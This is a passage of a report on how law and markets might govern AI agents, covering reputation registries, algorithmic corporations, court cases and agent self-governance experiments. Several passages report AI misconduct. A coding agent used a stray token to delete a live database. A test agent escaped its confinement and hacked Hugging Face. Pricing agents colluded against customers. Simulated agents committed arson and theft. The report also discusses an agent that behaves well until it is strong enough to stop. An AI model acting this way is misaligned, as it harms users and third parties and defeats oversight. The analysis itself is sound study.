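Suppose the translation seller from the earlier example handles $1,000 of orders, earns 10% and could steal 80%, and a new name costs $50. Without a stake, the seller makes $650 more by cheating than by being honest, so a $650 stake would remove that gain. If the seller grows to $10,000 of orders, the gain rises to $6,950 and the $50 hardly matters. A good reputation that brings in more orders therefore increases both the income from honest work and the temptation to steal, and a flat registration fee deters only small sellers. This calculation leaves out future income, which keeps many sellers honest, so a smaller stake might suffice in practice. But future income deters theft less when sellers can win customers quickly under a new name.

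Xiong and colleagues estimated the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation on ERC-8004 at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. They flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probable Sybil identities. Removing those reviewers' feedback left 87% of the rated agents on Base with no valid ratings. The registry also sets no scale for ratings, so a single extreme rating can distort an average. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one more rating of about minus 155,000 would have brought that mean to zero. The standard's designers warn against relying on raw averages and expect others to build filters, but the system they envisioned for rating reviewers did not yet exist.

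A registry can respond in several ways, each with a drawback. It can distrust newcomers until they have built a record, but this penalises honest newcomers too. It can demand a stake that grows with the seller's business, but this ties up money that honest sellers could use. It can verify the person behind each name and refuse that person's next registration, but this sacrifices some privacy. *AgentValve* (2026) instead limits the damage fake identities can do. Each honest agent decides how much to risk on the agents it knows, and fake identities can't raise the total that honest agents have risked on their group by vouching for one another.

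### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, to supply both thin and thick identity. Like other companies, it would be a legal person that could own property and make contracts in its own name. AIs would run it and humans would own it. The owners would have to disclose their ownership, which many American states do not require of owners of limited liability companies.

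The owner first gives an AI manager a master key, which lets it sign contracts, spend the A-corp's money and settle its lawsuits. The manager can also issue tokens with narrower powers. In the router case, one copy might have a token to inspect the network's settings without changing them, another might have one to spend up to $100, and the GPT-7 service could only look and advise. A bank or supplier would check each token against a public registry in a fraction of a second, without needing to know whether two copies were the same agent or whether either would exist tomorrow.

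Anything an AI does under the A-corp's certificate counts as the A-corp's own act, and the A-corp cannot escape liability by arguing that a subagent exceeded its instructions. If the act causes harm, a court can take the A-corp's property. The owners normally risk only what they invested, but courts could take their other assets if they had underfunded the A-corp or used it for fraud, and owners who ordered the wrongful act would be personally liable. The proposal would eventually make A-corps compulsory for agents that take significant public actions, and would require businesses to check credentials. A voluntary scheme would not protect a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, who never chose to deal with the AI, and money launderers would not choose to check credentials because they would rather not know whom they are paying.

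The certificate should provide thin identity wherever someone checks it. It fits the router case poorly, because the neighboring networks accepted default passwords, and a device that does so will not check for a certificate. An act legally counts as an A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's certificate, so an agent would have reason to leave its break-ins unsigned even if it signed its purchases. Penalties for acting without a certificate would help only after someone had traced the agent by other means.

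### Would agents share control only with agents that share their goals?

Thick identity is supposed to emerge without anyone inspecting the agents. The premise is that an agent needs resources to achieve any goal, especially computing power, without which it cannot run. Inside an A-corp, the keyholder controls those resources. If it gives a master key to an agent with other goals, that agent can spend everything on its own projects or commit a crime for which the A-corp will be liable. The original keyholder could not sue, because the law does not recognise it apart from the A-corp. It therefore has strong reason to give broad powers only to agents it is confident share its goals, and narrow powers to all others.

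Suppose one Claude instance holds an A-corp's key and has been told to book a flight to Istanbul, while another has been told to book one to Copenhagen. The first might let the second research cars to the airport, then book one, and give it more powers as trust grows. Some keyholders will misjudge their partners, and rival controllers will then race to spend the money until the A-corp runs out. The A-corps that survive would be those whose controllers work toward the same goals, and a court could deter them by taking their property without knowing how many agents were inside.

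Parts of this are plausible, and human firms work somewhat like it, but nobody appears to have tested the central step. Arbel and colleagues built a simulation that lets readers watch language models respond to changing legal penalties, but it doesn't test how models would hand out keys. Even the evidence that models respond to incentives is mixed, as the audit notices in Ozer and Nti's experiments showed. A direct test would give AI managers a budget, offer them helpers with hidden aims, and record which helpers got the master key.

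The argument also depends on managers having long-running goals. An AI that manages a warehouse will still need its money next month. The router assistant finished in twenty minutes, and if it only wanted a faster connection, a fine three months later would not affect that goal. The property also belongs to the human owner, who can withdraw it and close the company. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that owners might reward good managers by letting them spend some of the assets on their own goals. Without such an arrangement, the manager may have little at stake beyond the task.

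If managers cannot read one another's goals, the fallback is competition between A-corps, which would remove the badly organised ones. But an A-corp can also prosper by harming people who never trace the harm to it, and an owner whose A-corp fails could register another. The reply is that registration and capital requirements would make this costly, and that splitting a business into many companies hampers the business. Gatta's model suggests that the capital requirement would have to rise with the volume of business to have much effect.

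### Objections and replies

The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms, mainly because they would be useful to criminals. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would make crime harder by tying each act to a known owner. Their argument holds only if the registry names the true owners.

Another objection is that the proposal treats programs as if they had human desires and fears. A fine works on people partly because it hurts. The reply is that the scheme doesn't require an AI to feel anything, only to adjust its behavior when a course of action becomes worse for its goal. Even bacteria change direction when the nutrients around them change. This seems a fair answer to the objection.

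People who study AI safety also worry about an agent that behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop. An A-corp might help such an agent by letting it build up wealth legally. Arbel and colleagues respond that the agent would seek resources anyway, and that wealth inside an A-corp is at least visible and open to seizure. They add that a lawful route to its goals would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from trade would have reason to resist a rogue. These replies are strongest while courts can still seize the property, but the worry is about what happens when they no longer can. Other A-corps are also less likely to resist if most of them run on the same model and share its flaws. Arbel and colleagues recognise this danger when they suggest that voters could require more variety in how companies train AIs.

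The last objection is that successful A-corps could come to own much of the economy and leave people with little power. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the gains from automation might go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, perhaps as a basic income. People would keep the vote and could bar AIs from critical sectors. These remedies would work only if voters still controlled the state after most of the wealth had moved to AI-run firms, which is part of what the critics doubt.

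## How human law treats harm by and between programs

The A-corp is still only a proposal. Courts today apply rules written for people to disputes between programs, and usually look to whoever wrote or ran the programs. This works well enough for a simple debt. If the translation seller takes $40 and delivers nothing, the shop owner has an ordinary claim for breach of contract against the seller's owner, even though both owners were asleep when their programs made the deal. The law is harder to apply when the result depends on what somebody knew or intended.

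### A trade at 250 times the market price

The best-known case on bargains between programs comes from Singapore, where Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. Quoine was also the exchange's main market-maker. Its software, the Quoter Program, kept offering to buy and sell so that customers could always find someone to trade with. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine changed some passwords on 13 April 2017 and forgot to update the Quoter Program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, and it stopped placing new orders to trade ether, a cryptocurrency, against bitcoin. Nobody noticed, because someone had disabled the warning message for such failures.

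Customers gradually used up the remaining orders. By the night of 19 April, so few were left that the exchange's software classed two customers who had borrowed ether as unlikely to repay, and automatically bought ether on their behalf at the lowest price on offer.

That price came from a program belonging to B2C2, another trading firm. Maxime Boonen, a director, had designed it to work out its prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. He had added a fixed price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the program could keep running if there were too few orders. One ether was then worth about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades the program sold roughly 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin.

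At 6.15 the next morning B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account. B2C2 sued, citing Quoine's terms of use, under which a completed order was irreversible.

### Whose knowledge counts, and when

Quoine's main defense was that the two customers had traded by mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what B2C2 knew or should have known, and nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

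In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Quoine asked the Singapore International Commercial Court to imagine the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange just before the deal, where the mistake would have been obvious. The trial judge refused because both sides had chosen to trade with no people present. He contrasted trading software with a kitchen blender, whose user has a purpose at the moment of turning it on. The purpose behind a trading program is the programmer's and dates from when the code was written. He therefore examined what the programmer, Boonen, had in mind when adding the fixed price.

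Four of the five appeal judges agreed, but would also count anything the programmer, or the person running the program, learned between the writing of the code and the making of the contract. Otherwise a trader who discovered a fault on the exchange could leave the program running to exploit it, and then argue that the code was written without knowledge of the fault.

The judges had to decide whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever pay 10 bitcoin for an ether, and whether he had set the price to profit from such mistakes. They found neither. Boonen had lowered the price twice, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10. He thought a sale at that price unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen. The majority added that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about a term of the contract, which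 was enough to rule out the stricter rule. The trades were therefore valid, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them. B2C2 did not get the bitcoin itself, because bitcoin's price had risen so far by the trial that the judge thought handing it over would cause Quoine substantial hardship. He left damages to a later hearing.

Jonathan Mance, the fifth appeal judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He thought the court should have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and that B2C2's email answered that question. He objected that the majority's approach required Boonen to have foreseen, months in advance, that only a mistake could ever trigger his price. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and people who use them do not thereby accept every result of a breakdown. A breakdown could happen with nobody at fault, for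 example if a mouse ate through a cable.

The majority answered that the traders had committed themselves to this way of dealing and could have bargained for a right to review the results. Mance replied that judges developed the law of mistake for situations that people could have covered in a contract but didn't. He seems to have the stronger argument on fairness, since B2C2 would have lost only a windfall. But the majority's rule lets traders rely on a completed deal without wondering how a judge will later view it.

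### Agents that nobody programmed line by line

The majority confined its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. B2C2's program did exactly what Boonen had programmed it to do, so it made sense to examine his state of mind. An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same message, and nobody wrote code specifying either response. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for computers that could "be said to have a mind of [their] own".

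Suppose an agent is selling a used camera worth $400 for its owner. Another agent misplaces a decimal point and bids $4,000, and the seller's agent accepts. The company that trained the model never thought about cameras, and the company that made it into a shopping assistant wrote only general advice on negotiating. The owner typed "get a good price" and went to bed. Nobody knew of the mistake or planned to exploit it, so on the majority's approach the sale would probably stand. Low and Mik, two academic critics of the trial judgment, had warned that even with simpler programs, a trader who is never aware of making a contract can't know that the other side has made a mistake. The majority answered by considering the types of mistake a programmer had foreseen, which helps little if no programmer foresaw any.

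Mance's approach is easier to apply to such an agent. A judge can decide what a reasonable seller would have thought of a $4,000 bid without first finding the person who set the price. But his approach would leave completed deals open to challenge. Mance accepted that a court might have to let a trade stand once an innocent third party had bought the bitcoin. Because agents may resell within seconds, that exception could cover many cases.

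Unlike Boonen's program, agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act, as the coding agents in Ozer and Nti's experiments did, and that reasoning can become evidence. The log of the camera sale, for example, might include the words "the buyer has clearly mistyped, accept before it notices". If a human employee had thought this while making the sale, the law would usually treat the employer as knowing it too. It is unsettled whether a program's log should have the same effect. A cautious court could avoid the question by using the log only to show how obvious the mistake was.

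### Which person did it

When a program harms a person, a court first has to decide whose act it was. Under agency law, an agent's acts bind the principal if they fall within the authority that the principal gave the agent or led others to believe the agent had. A program can't be an agent in this sense because it isn't a legal person, and courts tend to treat what it does as the act of whoever used it. In a case decided in 2024, Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

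In an important 2026 ruling on AI agents, the Ninth Circuit also treated the program as a tool, but as the customer's tool. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and that its actions violated Amazon's terms of service. In March, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that Amazon had not authorized the access, even if its customers had.

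On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order. The hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, and the judges held that the assistant, "however advanced", was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the users had therefore accessed Amazon, through their own computers, and Perplexity had not. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could turn ordinary users of agents into criminals. They kept the ruling narrow and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under tort law, which compensates people for wrongs such as negligence. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place in September.

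Calling the agent a tool therefore does not fully settle who bears the legal risk. Amazon can still bind its customers through its terms of service, so the risk may have moved to them. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman adds that a software provider may become the legally relevant actor if it helps its users enough, though nobody has yet established how much help that takes.

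Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026, describing them as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google had argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. The case differs from the Perplexity case partly in its facts, since Google wrote and published the summaries itself, while Comet's users gave the instructions.

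### Carelessness

Negligence is the most general route to compensation. The victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Such a claim might involve many people. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident from April 2026 at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment had a problem with its login details, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the firm's live database.

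A car rental business that lost its bookings could ask why the token was stored in that file, who let the agent read it, and why the token was allowed to delete the database. These questions concern people's decisions, and a court could answer them without settling what the agent "decided". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has likewise declined to treat AI agents as independent actors.

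The reasoning is less convincing when everyone behaved sensibly. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne doubts that negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to third parties. An owner who chose a good agent, limited its powers and watched it closely has not been negligent, so the victim bears the loss.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law is narrower than its popular description, a ban on "the AI did it", because defendants may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that the victim was partly to blame. The victim must still prove negligence or some other basis for liability.

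In England the legal profession has mostly concluded that the existing rules are adequate. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, published a statement on AI harm that nobody caused deliberately. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports its conclusion that victims already have remedies in contract, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and defamation. The statement is influential but does not bind judges. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the draft defined AI as autonomous technology, meaning that its outputs are unpredictable, its reasoning is opaque and its users have limited control. These features make fault hard to prove. 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published* notes that the statement also covers a professional's possible liability for failing to use AI, so caution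 about agents may not always be a defense.

### Defective products

Under product liability, a victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, requires a person to show only that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes in a device or over the internet. When judging whether software was defective, a court may consider how it could change by learning after its release. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link if the victim shows that it is likely. Courts can also order manufacturers to disclose evidence.

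This is the biggest recent change in the law, but it would still not cover most of the cases in this report. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data they did not use professionally. The shop owner's missing $40 is a purely financial loss, so it does not qualify. PocketOS could not claim either, because it is a company and its data were professional. The directive also keeps a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Makers of agents would presumably rely on this defense often, although member states may remove it.

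A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with financial losses by letting courts presume in some negligence claims that the defendant's fault had caused an AI's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, seeing no prospect of agreement. A business harmed by an agent still has to rely on each member state's ordinary negligence law. The gap between Britain and the EU is therefore smaller for businesses than for consumers, though Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) describes the two as having different philosophies of regulation.

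### Where these routes fail

In the summer of 2026, AI agents with well-known owners were involved in incidents where it was unclear who had done wrong. During tests, an OpenAI agent found an unknown flaw in the system confining it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's agents had been told that their surroundings were simulated, but a configuration error had connected them to real companies. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general view that neither company broke American hacking law, partly because that law requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear answer in the law. A negligence claim by the hacked companies would have a better chance, since both developers could be found and could pay.

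Often the victim has nobody to sue because the agent's owner can't be found. The agent may also combine a model from one company with changes by a second, instructions from a third and open-source code from volunteers on several continents. European law makes each liable manufacturer of a product responsible for the whole loss, so the victim doesn't have to divide it among them, but it exempts people who share free software outside any business. Even an owner who can be traced may have no money. A student who lets an agent trade stocks with $500 can cause a loss of $500,000 and be unable to repay it.

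Money in an agent's wallet does not solve this problem under present American law, because the wallet can send payments but cannot be held legally responsible for them (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026). The revised directive invites member states to set up public funds for victims when nobody is liable or the liable party is insolvent, much as many countries already compensate people hit by uninsured drivers. Such a fund does nothing to make future agents safer unless the people who deploy agents have to finance it.

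### Registration or personality

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe two ways to guarantee that somebody can be sued. The law could require any agent that makes contracts to be registered to an identified person or organisation, who would be accountable for everything the agent did. Or it could give the agent legal personality, so that people could sue it in its own name. They point out that human identity is also partly a legal invention. China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames to collect taxes, and ancient Athenians needed registered citizenship to own land or enforce a contract in court.

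Registration would change the law a great deal, though it looks like the more modest reform. Few legal systems hold people liable for things they could neither foresee nor prevent, and even strict product liability has exceptions for unforeseeable misuse. Agency law also limits a principal's liability to what the agent had real or apparent authority to do. That limit is hard to apply to an agent whose only instruction was to make a million dollars. Full liability might make owners careful, or it might mean that only companies large enough to insure agents could use them.

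Legal personality avoids these objections by leaving the owner out, but it raises others. The agent would need assets in its own name and under its control, which a court could seize to pay damages. Without them, a victim could win in court and collect nothing. These assets provide most of the practical benefit, but a legislature could achieve the same thing without legal personality by requiring a deposit or insurance from every registered owner. Personality has a distinct advantage only when the owner is missing. The A-corp combines the two approaches by having a legal person hold the assets and keeping its human owners' names on record.

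### Arresting the ship

Shipping law has dealt with missing owners for centuries. A ship can do serious damage in a port its owner has never visited, and the owner may be a shell company in a country that ignores foreign judgments. Maritime courts therefore allow an action *in rem*, a lawsuit against the ship itself. A claimant, such as the owner of a damaged dock, asks the court for a warrant, and once an officer serves it on the ship, the ship may not leave. The owner can appear and put up security to have the ship released while the case continues. If nobody appears, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimants from the proceeds.

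Leibo and colleagues would extend this to agents that have outlived or lost their owners. A court could seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software. Seizing funds is more promising, because a court can order a company that issues stablecoins to freeze the tokens at a given address. Arresting software is harder. A court can order a cloud provider to suspend the account on which an agent runs, but a program, unlike a ship, can be running from a copy elsewhere.

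American law on internet domain names is a closer precedent than the law on ships. If someone registers a domain name that trades on another firm's trademark and then cannot be found, the trademark's owner may sue the domain name itself where the registry is located. The court can cancel or transfer the name but cannot award damages. This works because a single registry controls every domain with the same ending. A register of agents could give a court similar control, provided that businesses refused to deal with agents whose registration had been cancelled.

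A claimant can recover no more than the value of what the court seizes. A freighter may be worth tens of millions of dollars, while an agent's wallet may hold $200 and its software may be a free download. Someone with a large claim against the agent would get little unless the law had required it to hold more.

An action *in rem* does not require anyone to believe that the ship is a person. American courts have traditionally spoken as though the ship were the wrongdoer, but in 1998 Britain's House of Lords held, in a case about the *Indian Grace*, that such an action is really against the owners. The procedure survives under either theory. Leibo and colleagues present the arrest of agents as a form of personhood, but a legislature could adopt the remedy without calling agents persons.

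### The dispute over electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with harm by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One long-term option was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for paying for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter the following year. They argued that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and that no existing model of legal personality fitted them. Treating robots as persons in the way humans are would give them a claim to human rights such as dignity and citizenship, while the model used for companies would require humans behind them. The Commission never proposed the status, and by 2020 the Parliament itself was calling legal personality for AI unnecessary.

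The argument about human rights is the weaker part of the letter. Companies can own property and be sued without being citizens, and if personhood is a bundle, as Leibo and colleagues suggest, a legislature can choose which rights to include. The letter's point about companies is stronger, because a company's directors can be fined, disqualified or imprisoned, whereas an electronic person with nobody behind it can lose only its assets.

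Another objection to giving programs legal personality is that people could use it to escape the consequences of their own acts, as Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in "Of, For, and By the People" (2017). A trader might set up a risky agent as a legal person with $1,000, collect the profits if its bets succeeded, and leave the victims to share the $1,000 if they failed. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News.

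Defenders reply that companies already pose this danger and the law has responses to it. Courts can sometimes reach shareholders' own assets, a power that the A-corp proposal would keep, and regulators make banks hold capital in proportion to their risks. Giving an agent legal personality need not release anyone else from liability, because a statute could let the victim sue the agent and its owner together. If an agent has no owner, there is no human responsibility left to obscure, though critics could fairly answer that a special status for ownerless agents would encourage people to abandon them. Keeping the last known owner liable would reduce that temptation.

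The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. The laws were aimed at least as much at campaigns to give rights to nature. Utah's also covers bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects, so a river there could not be a legal person, as the Whanganui River is in New Zealand.

These bans may be easier to avoid than they look. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that under some American company statutes a person could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement under which it does whatever a program decides, and then resign as its last member. The program would then control a legal person without being one. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would prevent such arrangements by barring AI systems from managing companies or owning property.

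### Could a program be the claimant?

Everything so far has concerned programs as defendants, but an agent can also be the victim of another agent, and at present it has no claim of its own. The shop owner can sue over the $40 because it was the shop owner's money. Shipping law has the same asymmetry. After a collision, a court may arrest the ship at fault, but the owners of the damaged ship bring the claim.

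A court could calculate a program's financial losses without deciding whether the program suffered. Suppose a dishonest supplier tricks a purchasing agent out of $40 and feeds it false data that corrupt its memory. Restoring last night's backup costs $3, and the agent misses half a day's business worth $60, so the loss is $103. Compensation for pain or distress would require evidence that the agent can feel them, which nobody has. For some wrongs, an order to delete a false review or return a stolen key would be more useful than money.

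If the agent has an owner, however, that $103 is already the owner's loss, and a separate claim for the agent would either compensate the same loss twice or take the money from the owner. A program would need its own claim only if it held property that belonged to nobody else. Legislatures might still want to allow this for practical reasons. Hadfield and Koh note that companies must register before they can sue or be sued, and that this makes both sides willing to contract. An ownerless agent that could be sued but could not sue would be easy to cheat, so it would have to demand payment in advance or rely on private arbitration. People who want fewer ownerless agents may see that as a good reason to leave the law as it is.

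## How groups of AI agents make rules for themselves

An agent that cannot sue a dishonest supplier can stop buying from it, and the supplier's other customers can do the same. Medieval merchants in Europe and miners in Gold Rush California kept order without a state to enforce their rules. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) presents a mathematical model of how such a system can remain stable.

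In their account, a social order is legal if an identifiable institution has deliberately classified some acts as wrong, wrongdoers face a penalty, and most behavior stays within the rules as a result. The institution could be a court, a merchants' guild or the elders of a village. It doesn't need police, because ordinary members can punish wrongdoers by refusing to deal with them. Requiring deliberate choice separates law from habits that nobody chose. This distinction matters for AI agents, which often act alike simply because they run on the same model.

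### Two buyers and a dishonest seller

Suppose two buyers, A and B, each pay the same seller $40 a week for a translation. A good translation costs the seller $22 to produce and is worth $60 to the buyer. Each week, the seller has a 20% chance with each buyer of being able to keep the money and deliver something worthless. Everyone values a dollar received next week at 90 cents today.

Cheating A saves the seller $22. If A alone refuses to buy the following week, the seller loses a profit of $18, worth $16.20 today, so cheating still pays. If B refuses too, the loss is $32.40 and cheating does not pay. With a price *P*, a cost *c* and a discount factor δ (here 0.9), a one-week boycott works only if both buyers join when

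δ(*P* − *c*) < *c* < 2δ(*P* − *c*)

Boycotting costs the buyers money too. A purchase from a seller who cheats at every opportunity is still worth 0.8 × $60 − $40 = $8 on average, and a buyer who boycotts gives that up. If A boycotts alone, A loses the $8 and the seller keeps cheating. If both boycott, and the seller expects them to do so again, the seller stops cheating and each purchase is worth $20. Although B was not the victim, it then gives up $8 and gains $12 in every later week. Each buyer therefore has reason to boycott only if it expects the other to join, now or soon.

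The buyers also have to agree on what counts as cheating. For example, A might consider a late translation worthless while B doesn't mind. Hadfield and Weingast assume that nobody else can work out a buyer's private standard, so the buyers need a public rule to act on. The rule can fit their standards quite badly. Let *r* be the share of the wrongs a buyer cares about that the rule also condemns. If the rule deters those wrongs, each purchase is worth 8 + 12*r* dollars. Once A has begun a boycott, B gains by joining as long as *r* is above about 0.07.

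A needs a better rule because it boycotts alone for a week, continues for a second week, and has to guess whether B will join by then. If A thinks there is an even chance that B will join, the rule must cover at least 31% of the deliveries A considers wrongful. If A puts the chance below about 16%, no rule is good enough and A never starts the boycott.

Once boycotts have begun to work, a buyer who doesn't join one shows that the rule no longer suits it. The other buyer stops expecting support, and the seller goes back to cheating. Each buyer pays $8 to prevent that. The rule therefore has to be public and stable, and it has to cover both buyers' complaints. But it only has to cover the buyers whose help is needed. Hadfield and Weingast point out that if two members of an elite can deter the seller between them, the rule may ignore a peasant who buys from the same seller. A community of agents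 could likewise leave out any customer whose boycott would make no difference.

### Whether AI agents fit the model

The buyers in the model live forever, deal with the same seller in every period and see everything the seller delivers to either of them. AI agents match this description only in part. They can read a long rulebook with almost no effort, and copies of one model will probably interpret it in much the same way. They have more trouble observing deliveries, and B would usually have to take A's word that no translation had arrived. The seller might also return under a new name before the boycott hurt it.

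A more serious difficulty is that many agents will make no future purchases that a boycott could protect. The shop owner's agent needs a catalogue translated by morning and may not exist next week. If it joins a boycott, the owner goes without a translation tonight, and later customers get most of the benefit. The owner, who will need more translations, is much more like the buyer in the model than the agent is. An agent could act on its principal's longer-term interests if the principal told it to honor boycotts, or if a marketplace kept a list of sellers that its members must avoid.

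Hadfield and Weingast also assume that the buyers cannot agree on a boycott beforehand. AI agents, however, can message each other, and they sometimes coordinate very quickly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, making a rule for themselves at their customers' expense. Without one, they matched each other's public prices to the penny. Acting alike does not help a group if the shared strategy is a bad one. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment.

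### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the most ambitious test of agents as lawmakers, placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns and left them running for 15 days. The agents had jobs, memories and more than 120 tools, including tools for punching, stealing and arson. They died if their energy ran out, and recharging cost credits. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used all four.

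Every town began with the same constitution of five articles. One article required agents to take part in votes and to use independent judgment. Another made an agent responsible for its past acts even after it copied or renamed itself, which is a simple answer to the problem of sellers who change their names. Any agent could propose a law, and a proposal passed if 70% of all agents in the town supported it. The proposer counted as a yes vote, so a proposal in a town of ten needed six more.

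The crime totals below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account of the study, and cover one representative run of each town.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the Grok town, two agents exchanged punches within hours of the start. About an hour later a third threatened one of them and stole its credits, and the victim threatened the thief in return. All ten agents were dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini town also failed, but peacefully. Its agents cast no votes and neglected to maintain their energy supply, and all of them died within a week.

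Victims could report crimes at the police station, but the reports had no effect, according to Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, who later reran the simulation with enforcement (*Guardrails Between Agents*, 2026). The towns therefore had a public classification of wrongs but lacked the reliable penalties that Hadfield and Weingast's model requires. The agents' instructions also gave them a reason to offend, by listing punching and threatening others among the ways to restore "influence", one of their basic needs. The same instructions said that violence was criminal.

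The mixed town suggests what agents do when nobody else will act. Two agents running on Gemini committed about nine in ten of the offences that Akkil and colleagues traced to individuals. One of them, Flora, twice burned down the home of Kade, an agent running on Claude. Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The agent with Kade's role in the all-Claude town committed no offences in 1,826 actions. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", in which an agent's conduct shifts towards that of the agents around it. But Kade's thefts could equally be retaliation by a victim with nowhere to complain.

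Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves, but seven of the ten had died by then, so fewer were left to commit crimes.

When the researchers repeated the runs, each town had the same broad outcome, though the numbers varied. They chose relatively cheap models because the runs were long, and they warn against treating the results as a ranking of the companies' models.

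### What a 98% vote shows

Agents in the Claude town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% were in favor, although the agents had been instructed not to "simply vote 'for' everything". They passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive agents, a reputation score system and a requirement that public research claims be testable. Akkil and colleagues regard approval of 55% to 85% as healthy and anything higher as rubber-stamping, but they take the number of votes as a sign that the agents were genuinely involved. Emergence AI is more critical and reports little meaningful dissent.

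The voting procedure may explain part of the 98% approval rate. A proposal passed automatically on its sixth vote in favor, so the last three agents might never vote on it. The Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, close to the minimum needed to pass one. Some opponents may have arrived too late to vote. The procedure cannot be the whole explanation, because the mixed town used the same one and its approval rate was only around 55%.

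A group can vote almost unanimously and still govern itself if its members argue over a proposal before they vote, as many committees do. Near-unanimity is less impressive when all the voters are copies of one model, because ten copies with the same inclinations may add little to the judgment of one and may all miss the same flaw. A useful test would be to have one agent propose a law that plainly harms the others and see whether they reject it.

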